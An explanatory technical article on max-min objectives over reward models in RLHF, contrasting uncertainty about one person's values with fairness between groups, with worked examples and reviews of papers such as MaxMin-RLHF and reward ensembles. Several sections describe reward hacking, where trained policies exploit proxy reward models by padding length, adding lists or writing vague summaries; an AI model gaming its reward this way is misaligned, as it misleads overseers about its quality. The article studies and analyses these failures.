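# Max-min objectives over reward models: uncertainty about one person's values versus fairness between groups

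## What does a max-min objective over reward models mean?

A max-min objective over reward models is a rule for training an AI system with several reward models, which are functions that each assign a score to every response the system might give. The developer trains the system to make the lowest score it earns from any of them as high as possible. Some researchers use this rule because they distrust their reward models and want protection in case one is wrong. Others have a separate reward model for each of several groups of people and want a system that does not serve one group at another's expense. Both uses involve the same calculation, so it is easy to miss that the results mean different things.

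### From human comparisons to a trained model

The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model by adjusting its policy, π. The policy gives the probability π(y | x) that the model answers a prompt x with a response y.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is a well-documented early example. The team first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which of any two responses a labeller would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to give responses that scored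 well on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence that Lambert calls post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Labellers supply choices, and a reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

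P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.4 gives the better response about a 60% chance, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the logistic formula follows exactly. Fitting a reward model means searching for the function r that makes the recorded choices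 most probable.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes no predicted choice, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. The InstructGPT team set zero by convention, shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Such a convention is harmless within a single reward model, but a max-min objective compares scores from different reward models, which requires a further assumption about how their scales line up.

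The last ingredient is a penalty. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this overoptimization. To limit it, developers charge the policy for straying from the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and gives reward less influence. Zeng and colleagues give the form of the best policy: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). This policy weights the starting model's probability for each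 response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

### The shared formula and its index

Now suppose there are several reward models, r₁, r₂ and so on. The value of a policy under reward model i, written V_i(π), is the average reward that the policy earns when r_i does the scoring. The max-min objective is

max over π of min over i of V_i(π)

Under a max-min objective, a policy's score is its lowest value across all the reward models, and the best policy is the one with the highest score. In practice, developers usually also subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy.

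The formula does not specify what the index i ranges over. In the epistemic reading, the reward models are rival hypotheses about one set of values, and at most one of them is right. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule of this kind that uses an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same target. The rule scores each response by the lowest reward that any member gives it, to stop a policy from exploiting one member's mistake. *RewardUQ* (2026) frames the problem with upper and lower confidence bounds around "the true underlying reward". In this reading, the spread among the reward models measures uncertainty about that true reward and should shrink with enough good data.

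In the distributive reading, the reward models represent different people or groups, all of whose interests count. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the minimum over sub-populations of the people who give feedback, and justifies it by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same minimum to measure egalitarian welfare, with one value V_m(π) for each party m. Even if all the reward models were perfectly accurate, they would still differ, because the people want different things.

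*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the minimum over reward models as a minimum over their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The two minimums are equal because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. One can picture an adversary who chooses the weights after seeing the policy. The weights are ambiguous in the same way as the index. A weight of 0.7 on r₁ could mean that r₁ has a 70% probability of being correct, or that it represents 70% of the users.

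### One table, read twice

Suppose an assistant has to comment on a short story and has three options: blunt criticism (A), a mix of criticism and encouragement (B), or warm encouragement (C). Reward function R₁ favours bluntness, and R₂ favours encouragement. The scores are invented, but their pattern is close to an example in which Zhong and colleagues give the middle option 1/2.

| Option | Score under R₁ | Score under R₂ | Lowest score |
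|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (mixed) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C (encouraging) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Max-min selects B. Tossing a coin between A and C does not beat it, since that earns 0.5 on average under each reward function. (With a middle score of 1/2 the coin toss would tie, which is the reason for using 0.6 here.)

On the epistemic reading, the story has one author, and the developer does not know whether she wants bluntness or encouragement. R₁ and R₂ are two guesses about what she wants. Choosing A gives her 1 if the first guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Choosing B gives her 0.6 whichever guess is right, which is 0.4 less than a developer who knew what she wanted could have given her. Only one of the two scores in B's row applies to her, so it would be a mistake to add them and credit B with 1.2 units of benefit.

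Now suppose the story is a set text on a writing course, and the assistant posts one comment for all the students to read. Half the students want bluntness and half want encouragement. The developer knows this, so the choice of comment involves no gamble. R₁ describes the first half and R₂ the second, so both scores in B's row now apply at the same time. Option A would give one half of the class exactly what it wants and the other half nothing. With B, each half gets 0.4 less than it would from its favourite comment, but neither ends up at zero. Any objection to A would be that some students lose out so that others can benefit, and learning more about the students would not remove that objection.

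An average with equal weights selects B, as max-min does, because B scores 0.6 and the other two options score 0.5 each. The two rules can disagree when the weights are unequal. If R₁ has more than 0.6 of the weight, the average selects A, while max-min still selects B because it ignores the weights. Whether it makes sense to ignore them depends on what the weights represent.

Ordinary training on a single reward model produces a very different policy. Suppose the starting model gives the three options equal probability, β is 0.1, and the developer has fitted only R₁. The formula for the best policy then gives option A a probability of about 98%. This policy has a value of 0.99 under R₁ and 0.01 under R₂. Those values are the same whether the result is a confident mistake about one author or a comment that fails half the class.

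Under either reading, the minimum over reward functions can be taken for a whole policy or for each response. Chakraborty and colleagues compute each group's average reward and then take the lowest average. The rule that Hahami and colleagues discuss takes the lowest reward for each response before any averaging. With the same starting model and β as above, the policy-level minimum produces a policy that chooses B about 58% of the time and splits the rest between A and C. The response-level minimum produces one that chooses B more than 99% of the time. The results differ because a mixture of A and C has a passable average under both reward functions, even though each response in the mixture scores poorly under one of them. The choice between these minimums does not correspond neatly to the two readings. Zhong and colleagues, for example, take the minimum over the values of whole policies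 to guard against estimation error, which is plainly an epistemic aim.

### Why the reading has to come from outside the formula

The feedback data mostly do not show which reading applies, because both kinds of spread start as people giving different answers. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their disagreements could come from inattention and unclear instructions, or from people with different values answering honestly, and the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

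*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the two alternatives noise and signal. Noise is unwanted variation that hides the true label, and better instructions can reduce it. Signal arises when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, which makes their disagreement worth recording. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites a growing body of work that objects to treating differing feedback as a noisy estimate of one correct preference, because it often reflects legitimate differences in values. By contrast, the standard Bradley-Terry setup has a single reward function r by default. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as Lambert's book, observes that this setup therefore assumes all annotators share one underlying preference. The survey treats differences among annotators and uncertainty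 about the reward model as separate statistical problems.

Calculating the two sources of spread separately does not settle whether an objective addresses uncertainty about one person's values or fairness between groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement within an ensemble separately from disagreement among human annotators. But it uses both to lower the system's confidence in an action, and treats the annotators' ratings as noisy samples of one reward. So even a method that measures human disagreement directly can use it only as a warning of error, without separately protecting any annotator's interests.

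The two readings let a developer make different claims after training. Suppose training has raised the lowest score from 0 to 0.6. If R₁ and R₂ are guesses about one author's values, the developer can make a claim about error, that she gets at least 0.6 provided one of the guesses is right. If they represent two halves of a class, the developer can make a claim about fairness, that each half gets at least 0.6, provided a score of 0.6 means as much for one half as for the other. A developer could establish the claim about the author without asking what anyone else wanted. Zhong and colleagues want both kinds of assurance, so they use two minima, one over the parties and one over the reward functions consistent with each party's data.

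## What does the minimum protect against when the reward models are guesses about one set of values?

A developer who trains on a single reward model trusts its scores even on responses unlike any that the labellers compared. Under the epistemic reading, taking the minimum over several models protects against errors in those scores, and how much it protects depends on where the guesses come from. Theorists usually keep every reward function that the comparison data have not ruled out, while experimenters usually train a handful of reward models and rely on them not all making the same mistake.

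### How the true reward falls while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization with a set-up that later studies have often copied. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

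They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the model in small steps. With either method the gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, the gold score R followed these curves:

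R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The team chose that formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it later fit a run with n up to 60,000.

Selection explains part of the problem. Suppose a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. Picking the response with the highest score then partly selects for favorable noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises in this case, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, its fall needs a further explanation. One possibility is that the proxy's errors are much larger on the unusual responses that heavy optimization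 finds.

The KL penalty did not prevent this in their experiments. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it was like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number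 of comparisons. They selected and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, and they used no human labels, so both the growth rate and the KL limit still need to be tested under realistic conditions.

### Keeping every reward function that the data allow

The best-fitting reward function may be badly wrong where data are thin, so one response is to stop relying on it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do this with a confidence set in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study the offline case, in which the developer collects all the comparisons before training the policy.

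They assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of p numbers that describe the prompt and response, typically taken from a language model with its last layer removed, and θ is a list of weights. Some unknown θ* gives the true reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to M comparisons gives an estimate θ̂, and the confidence set Θ contains every θ within a radius ρ of it:

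Θ = {θ : ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ ρ}, where ρ is roughly proportional to √((p + log(1/δ)) / M)

δ is the chance of error that the developer will accept. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the radius, apart from a small stabilizing term. The subscript Σ means that distance depends on the data. A small change in θ counts as a large distance in directions that the labellers' comparisons tested often, so the set is narrow in those directions and wide in the ones they rarely tested.

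The algorithm then gives each policy the lowest value that any θ in the set assigns to it:

V_low(π) = min over θ in Θ of θ · (φ̄(π) − v)

where φ̄(π) is the average description of the policy's responses and v is a reference description. Since comparisons leave the zero point open, the algorithm measures every value as a lead over this reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the description that is most common in the data. For their linear model the minimum has an exact solution:

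V_low(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − ρ · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

The minimum is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty, which is large when the policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that the labellers seldom compared. In practice, taking the minimum over many reward functions therefore penalizes a policy for giving responses about which there is little evidence.

The guarantee takes four steps. Let V*(π) be the policy's value under the true weights θ*, measured against the same reference.

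1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set Θ contains θ*. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their choice of radius.
2. Suppose it does. V_low(π) is the lowest value that any member of Θ gives the policy, and θ* is one of those members. Therefore V_low(π) ≤ V*(π).
3. Step 2 holds for every policy at once. In particular it holds for π̂, the policy that training selects because its V_low is highest.
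4. For any rival policy π′, it follows that V*(π̂) ≥ V_low(π̂) ≥ V_low(π′).

Pessimism improves on an ordinary estimate in step 3. An estimate can be right on average for each policy taken separately and still be too high for the chosen policy, because the developer chose that policy for its high estimate. A lower bound that holds for all policies together also holds for whichever one the developer chooses.

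Step 4 shows that the chosen policy's true value falls short of a rival policy π′'s by at most V*(π′) − V_low(π′), which is no more than twice the rival's penalty. The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, though it may be far worse than one they hardly cover.

The pessimistic rule can pass over a better option, as the earlier example of the author who wants comments on her short story shows. Suppose the data put a mixed comment 0.6 above the reference, give or take 0.1. A comment in verse is estimated at 0.9 above it, give or take 0.7 because the labellers saw almost no verse. Trusting the estimates means choosing verse, which could be worth as little as 0.2 to her. The pessimistic rule selects the mixed comment because its lower bound is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for verse. If the true values lie within those ranges, she gets at least 0.5 but may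 miss a comment worth 1.6. The proof does not explain why anyone should be cautious enough to accept that trade-off.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible responses in which trusting the best fit produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Under pessimism, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. This proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

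The linear assumption matters because, according to Zhu and colleagues, their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network. They treat penalties for straying from the starting policy as a practical substitute. Most of the theory still assumes a linear reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the same kind of confidence set and worst-case reward in the linear case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, also for a linear reward, that pessimistic selection can strictly beat plain best-of-n. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n, and its guarantee also depends on how well the dataset covers the best responses.

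Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that such sets account only for the uncertainty that comes from having finitely many comparisons, and not for uncertainty about φ itself, which the developer inherits from pretraining. Suppose φ contains nothing that distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, and the author cares about the difference. Then no θ describes her values, the first step of the proof fails, and more comparisons only shrink the set around a wrong answer.

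### Five reward models and a gold judge

An ensemble avoids the linear assumption by replacing the confidence set with a few trained networks. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made this approach familiar with an experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model as the policy, and proxy reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

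Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The team tried three ways to combine the scores for a prompt q and an answer a. One was the plain mean. Another, which they call worst-case optimization, was the minimum:

R_WCO(q, a) = min over i of R_i(q, a)

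The remaining rule, uncertainty-weighted optimization, took the mean and subtracted a multiple of the variance among the five scores. (The minimum here applies to each answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues apply theirs to a policy's average.)

Human annotators often have a disagreement rate of about 25%, so the team ran the experiment twice, once with the gold model's labels unchanged and once with 25% of them flipped. They tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Compared with the average result from a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

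All three rules, including the plain mean, achieved gains of that order, so the minimum alone does not explain those figures. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, were more stable. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean but not under either of them.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score. So under PPO, the ensemble helped largely by letting the developer use a much smaller penalty.

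The experiment fits the epistemic reading because the gold model defines the one true reward. Every flipped label is therefore a mistake, and disagreement among real annotators counts only as noise around that reward.

### What the ensemble's guarantee needs

Coste and colleagues give the reasoning behind the minimum in a sentence: if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, optimizing the minimum will not lead to overoptimization. The logic resembles step 2 above. If member j scores an answer at or below its true reward, then the lowest score is also at or below it:

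min over i of R_i(q, a) ≤ R_j(q, a) ≤ R*(q, a)

Member j can be a different model for each answer, so no member has to be right overall. Adding a model that scores every answer at minus 1,000 would meet the condition, but the bound would then be useless and the minimum would no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A useful ensemble therefore needs members that are accurate, and also cautious on some answers.

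The condition also has to hold for the answers that optimization selects, which is much more demanding. Suppose that each of five models independently has an even chance of scoring an answer too high. All five would then do so for about one answer in 32. A search through 12,500 answers would meet about 390 of these, and the search favours high scores. Independent errors make the minimum less likely to be too high, but they don't guarantee that it isn't. An ensemble of five seeds also has no equivalent of the confidence set's δ, a stated probability that the truth is no lower than the lowest guess.

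The arbitrary zero point also causes trouble here because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, each reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt. If one model adds 5, its score may never be the lowest for that prompt, and the minimum excludes it for no good reason. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models to keep the sum of the scores for each pair of responses close to zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) rescales each of its five proxies by a running mean and standard deviation before combining them. Calibration has a clear aim in this setting because every model estimates the same reward.

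### When every member makes the same mistake

Independence is the weak point. Suppose member i gives an answer the score r* + c + u_i, where r* is the true reward, c is an error that all the members share, and u_i is that member's own error. Then

min over i of (r* + c + u_i) = r* + c + min over i of u_i

Taking the minimum affects only the individual errors and leaves the shared error unchanged. If the individual errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the lowest of five is on average 1.16s below zero. This lowers the scores of all answers by about the same amount and barely changes their order. For example, if every member overrates bulleted lists by 2 points and s is 0.5, a list with a true reward of 0 scores about 1.4 on average, while an answer without a list and with a true reward of 1 scores about 0.4.

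Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this sort in real reward models. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent summaries of news. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, but when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to select the best of 16 responses, their selections differed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. A reward model that shared its pretraining with the one used for selection tended to overrate the same responses.

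That is a problem for ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed, as those of Coste and colleagues did. On the Reddit task with the largest reward models, best-of-n selection with a single model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Selection using the mean of an ensemble did so 87.3% of the time with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with different pretraining seeds.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining could be exploited. In the assistant data, about 8% of responses contained lists, whether or not the labellers preferred them. After training against the ensemble, about half did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the source post. Training for factual consistency produced short, vague news summaries with fewer numbers. The team averaged the members' scores in this analysis. A minimum might have done somewhat better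 on the lists, since training against a single member produced lists at that rate for only three of the five. But all the members rewarded the longer Reddit summaries and the vaguer news summaries, so no rule for combining their scores could have helped much there.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but poorly far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that distant region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When they do, their scores agree and the ensemble underestimates the uncertainty.

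The scores alone cannot reveal this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove with a short substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If we add some amount h to the true quality of a response and subtract h from every judge's error, the scores don't change, and neither does the disagreement among the judges. The same scores are therefore compatible with five accurate judges and with five that are all wrong by h. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer or fresh judgements from the person concerned.

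Shared error can also spoil the evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and then with a separate language model not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking with the separate model.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Worst-case ensembles remain in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explicitly follows Coste and colleagues in optimizing the lowest reward over an ensemble, and applies the idea to a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hahami and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and using a formula to derive a cautious score from it.

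*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward, with the gap shrinking as 1/√n. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the models are independent draws that approximate the true reward, such as models from different training runs. If every run has the same bias, the average converges to the true reward plus that bias, and adding more runs doesn't remove it.

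Measurements suggest that the assumption is often far off. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors have equal variance, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too low because it measures errors against another learned judge, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

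Using models from different developers does not guarantee a reliable reward either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports on a language model trained against the average verdict of four evaluators: Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, plus the Qwen model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept climbing. Because the reward was a mean, this result does not show how a minimum would have performed.

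In direct comparisons, the minimum has little advantage over the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found it slightly worse overall, though cautious rules had a slight lead when the reward models were small. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 mathematics problems, using five judges to choose among 32 candidate answers. The minimum picked a correct answer 13 times and the mean 12 times. The selected answer's score overstated its quality more under the minimum than under the mean, as it did under every other rule except one that weighted judges by how their errors vary together. This is a weak test, since the model writing the answers got only 3% of them right. But the ensemble did choose better answers than single judges, with less score inflation.

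The case for using several reward models is therefore stronger than the case for taking their minimum. The clearest evidence for taking the minimum is still Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, in which individual models had large errors and the true reward was known because the experimenters had defined it.

### The claim that a successful result supports

Suppose a developer builds a confidence set with δ = 0.05 and trains a policy whose pessimistic value is 0.5. The resulting bound is that the policy earns the person, on average, at least 0.5 more reward than the reference. The method produces a valid bound at least 95% of the time if one reward function describes what she wants, that function belongs to the assumed family, and her choices follow the assumed model.

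With an ensemble, the developer has no such percentage to quote, but can claim that the policy's true value is at least its average worst-case score, provided that for each response the policy gives, at least one member does not overestimate the reward. An experiment with a gold model shows only how much that model's score rose with the prompts and proxies tested. If the gold model combines many people's judgements, we can't tell from a 75% rise in its score how the benefit is divided among them.

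All of these statements concern the value of a policy under one reward function, and none compares one person's share with another's. The ensemble member with the lowest score does not represent a person who received less than the others, so the developer can drop it without wronging anyone if it proves to be mistaken.

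## What does the minimum do when the reward models stand for different groups?

When each reward model represents a group of people, a low score means that some people are getting less than others, and dropping that model would only hide the problem. Maximizing the minimum directs training towards whichever group currently receives the least. Chakraborty and colleagues base their method, MaxMin-RLHF, on a theorem about what happens when a developer fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. The theorem is a good argument against using a single reward model, but a much weaker argument for maximizing the minimum.

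### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose the comparisons come from several groups, and group u supplies a share η_u of them. A single reward model fitted to all the data tries to match how often people in general chose one response over another. That frequency is a weighted average of the groups' own preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σ_u η_u · P_u(y₁ preferred to y₂)

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose an encouraging comment over a blunt one nine times in ten, and 20% from people who do so one time in ten. The pooled frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a reward lead of about 1.05 for encouragement. The lead would be the same if everyone mildly preferred encouragement, choosing it 74% of the time, so the minority's preference for bluntness can't be detected from it.

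The reward model averages the two groups' preferences, but training then magnifies the majority's lead. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two comments equal probability, the best policy for the pooled reward chooses the encouraging comment more than 99.99% of the time.

Theorem 1 in MaxMin-RLHF puts a lower limit on this kind of loss. Let π_u be the policy that would be best for group u alone. The alignment gap is the amount by which a policy π falls short of it, by group u's own standards:

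gap_u(π) = F_u(π_u) − F_u(π), where F_u(π) = V_u(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The proof starts by measuring how far apart two groups' preferences are. For a single pair of responses, this distance is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. The pooled preference lies 0.64 from the minority's and only 0.16 from the majority's, because each group's distance from the pool is the full 0.8 multiplied by the other group's share. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference in choice probabilities implies a difference in rewards of at least a certain size. Different rewards lead to different best policies, and the difference between the policies costs the group some value. The bound has this form:

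gap_u ≥ C · [ε(1 − η_u)]² / β²

C collects constants that describe the reward features and the policy. ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the distance between them. With more, it is how much further group u is from some other group than the rest are. The published formula lacks the square because the last step of the proof drops it, but this doesn't change the direction of the result. The guaranteed gap is therefore larger for a more distinctive group and smaller for one that supplies more of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues assume a linear reward and unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data from the same mix of people would not close the gap.

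### Finding the groups and training for the lowest one

A developer often does not know which group each person belongs to. Algorithm 2 in the paper works it out from their choices:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each reward model makes their recorded choices, and assign them to the model that makes those choices most probable.
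3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons made by the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

This is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for finding hidden clusters. It requires a record of who made each choice, and enough choices from each person to assign them to a cluster. People in the same cluster don't necessarily share the same values, since the paper's appendix also lists differences in expertise and quality control as causes of diverse preferences.

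Algorithm 1 then trains the policy:

1. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, less the usual KL penalty.
4. Return to step 1.

If an update helps one group at another's expense, the second group may then have the lowest reward, and the next update will aim to raise it. Training can therefore alternate between groups, and each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. Group size does not affect which group is chosen, although a small group may have supplied too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model.

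### What the experiments compared

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated people preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced reviews that were very positive but too long for the minority. Max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short.

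This conflict was easy to resolve because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short positive review could please both groups. Maximizing an average that gave the minority's reward model enough weight might have produced the same solution.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and pairs of groups that wanted opposite things. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer, for example, answers that an elementary school student could easily understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds, but the developers had set the number of groups to two, and the instructions made the groups very different.

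Pooling hurt the minority, as the theorem predicts. When equal numbers of users wanted simple and expert answers, the pooled reward model predicted the choices of those who wanted expert answers with an accuracy of 0.704. When they were outnumbered two to one, its accuracy for them fell to 0.488, and at ten to one it fell to 0.42, worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. The model's accuracy for the majority was 0.716.

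Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, judged by each group's preferences. In the pooled runs at ten to one, the groups that wanted expert and unfriendly answers were the minorities.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Friendly | Unfriendly |
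|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with pooling at ten to one, max-min gained 15 percentage points for the group that wanted expert answers and almost 11 for the group that wanted unfriendly answers. But the max-min policy seems to have learned from an even split of users, so pooling at one to one is the fairer comparison. Compared with that, max-min gained 8 points for the first group and 3 for the second. In a third pair of groups, one wanted concise answers and the other wanted detailed ones, and max-min gained 2 points for the group that wanted detailed answers.

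With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt yields one independent verdict, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also served as both annotator and judge. Max-min's win rates in the friendly and unfriendly columns add up to 113%. If both groups had judged the same answers on friendliness alone, each win for one group would have been a loss for the other, and the total would have been about 100%. The judge may have rewarded something both groups wanted, such as a more helpful answer, in which case part of the gain didn't come from dividing benefits between them.

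### Why the theorem does not single out the minimum

The theorem and every baseline in these tables use one pooled reward model. A developer who accepts the theorem has a reason to fit separate reward models, but still has to choose how to combine them. The developer could, for example, average them with equal weights or maximise the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' values together. Chakraborty and colleagues tested neither. They recognise that separate reward models do not determine how one policy should serve everyone, and they take the minimum from the egalitarian rule, which needs a separate defence.

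Averaging separately fitted rewards differs from pooling comparisons, even if the weights are the groups' shares of the population. Suppose 60% of people choose response A over response B 85% of the time, while the other 40% choose B 99% of the time. A wins 51.4% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward model slightly favours A. Separate reward models give A a lead of 1.73 for the majority and B a lead of 4.60 for the minority. The population-weighted average of those rewards favours B by about 0.8, because the minority's more consistent choices produce a larger reward gap. An average with equal group weights would favour B by more. Both averaging and taking the minimum require a unit of reward to mean the same for both groups.

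A shared max-min policy doesn't escape the alignment gap either. Substituting the formula for each group's best policy into the definition of the gap gives an exact result:

gap_u(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_u)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so if two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a zero gap for both, whichever rule the developer uses to choose it.

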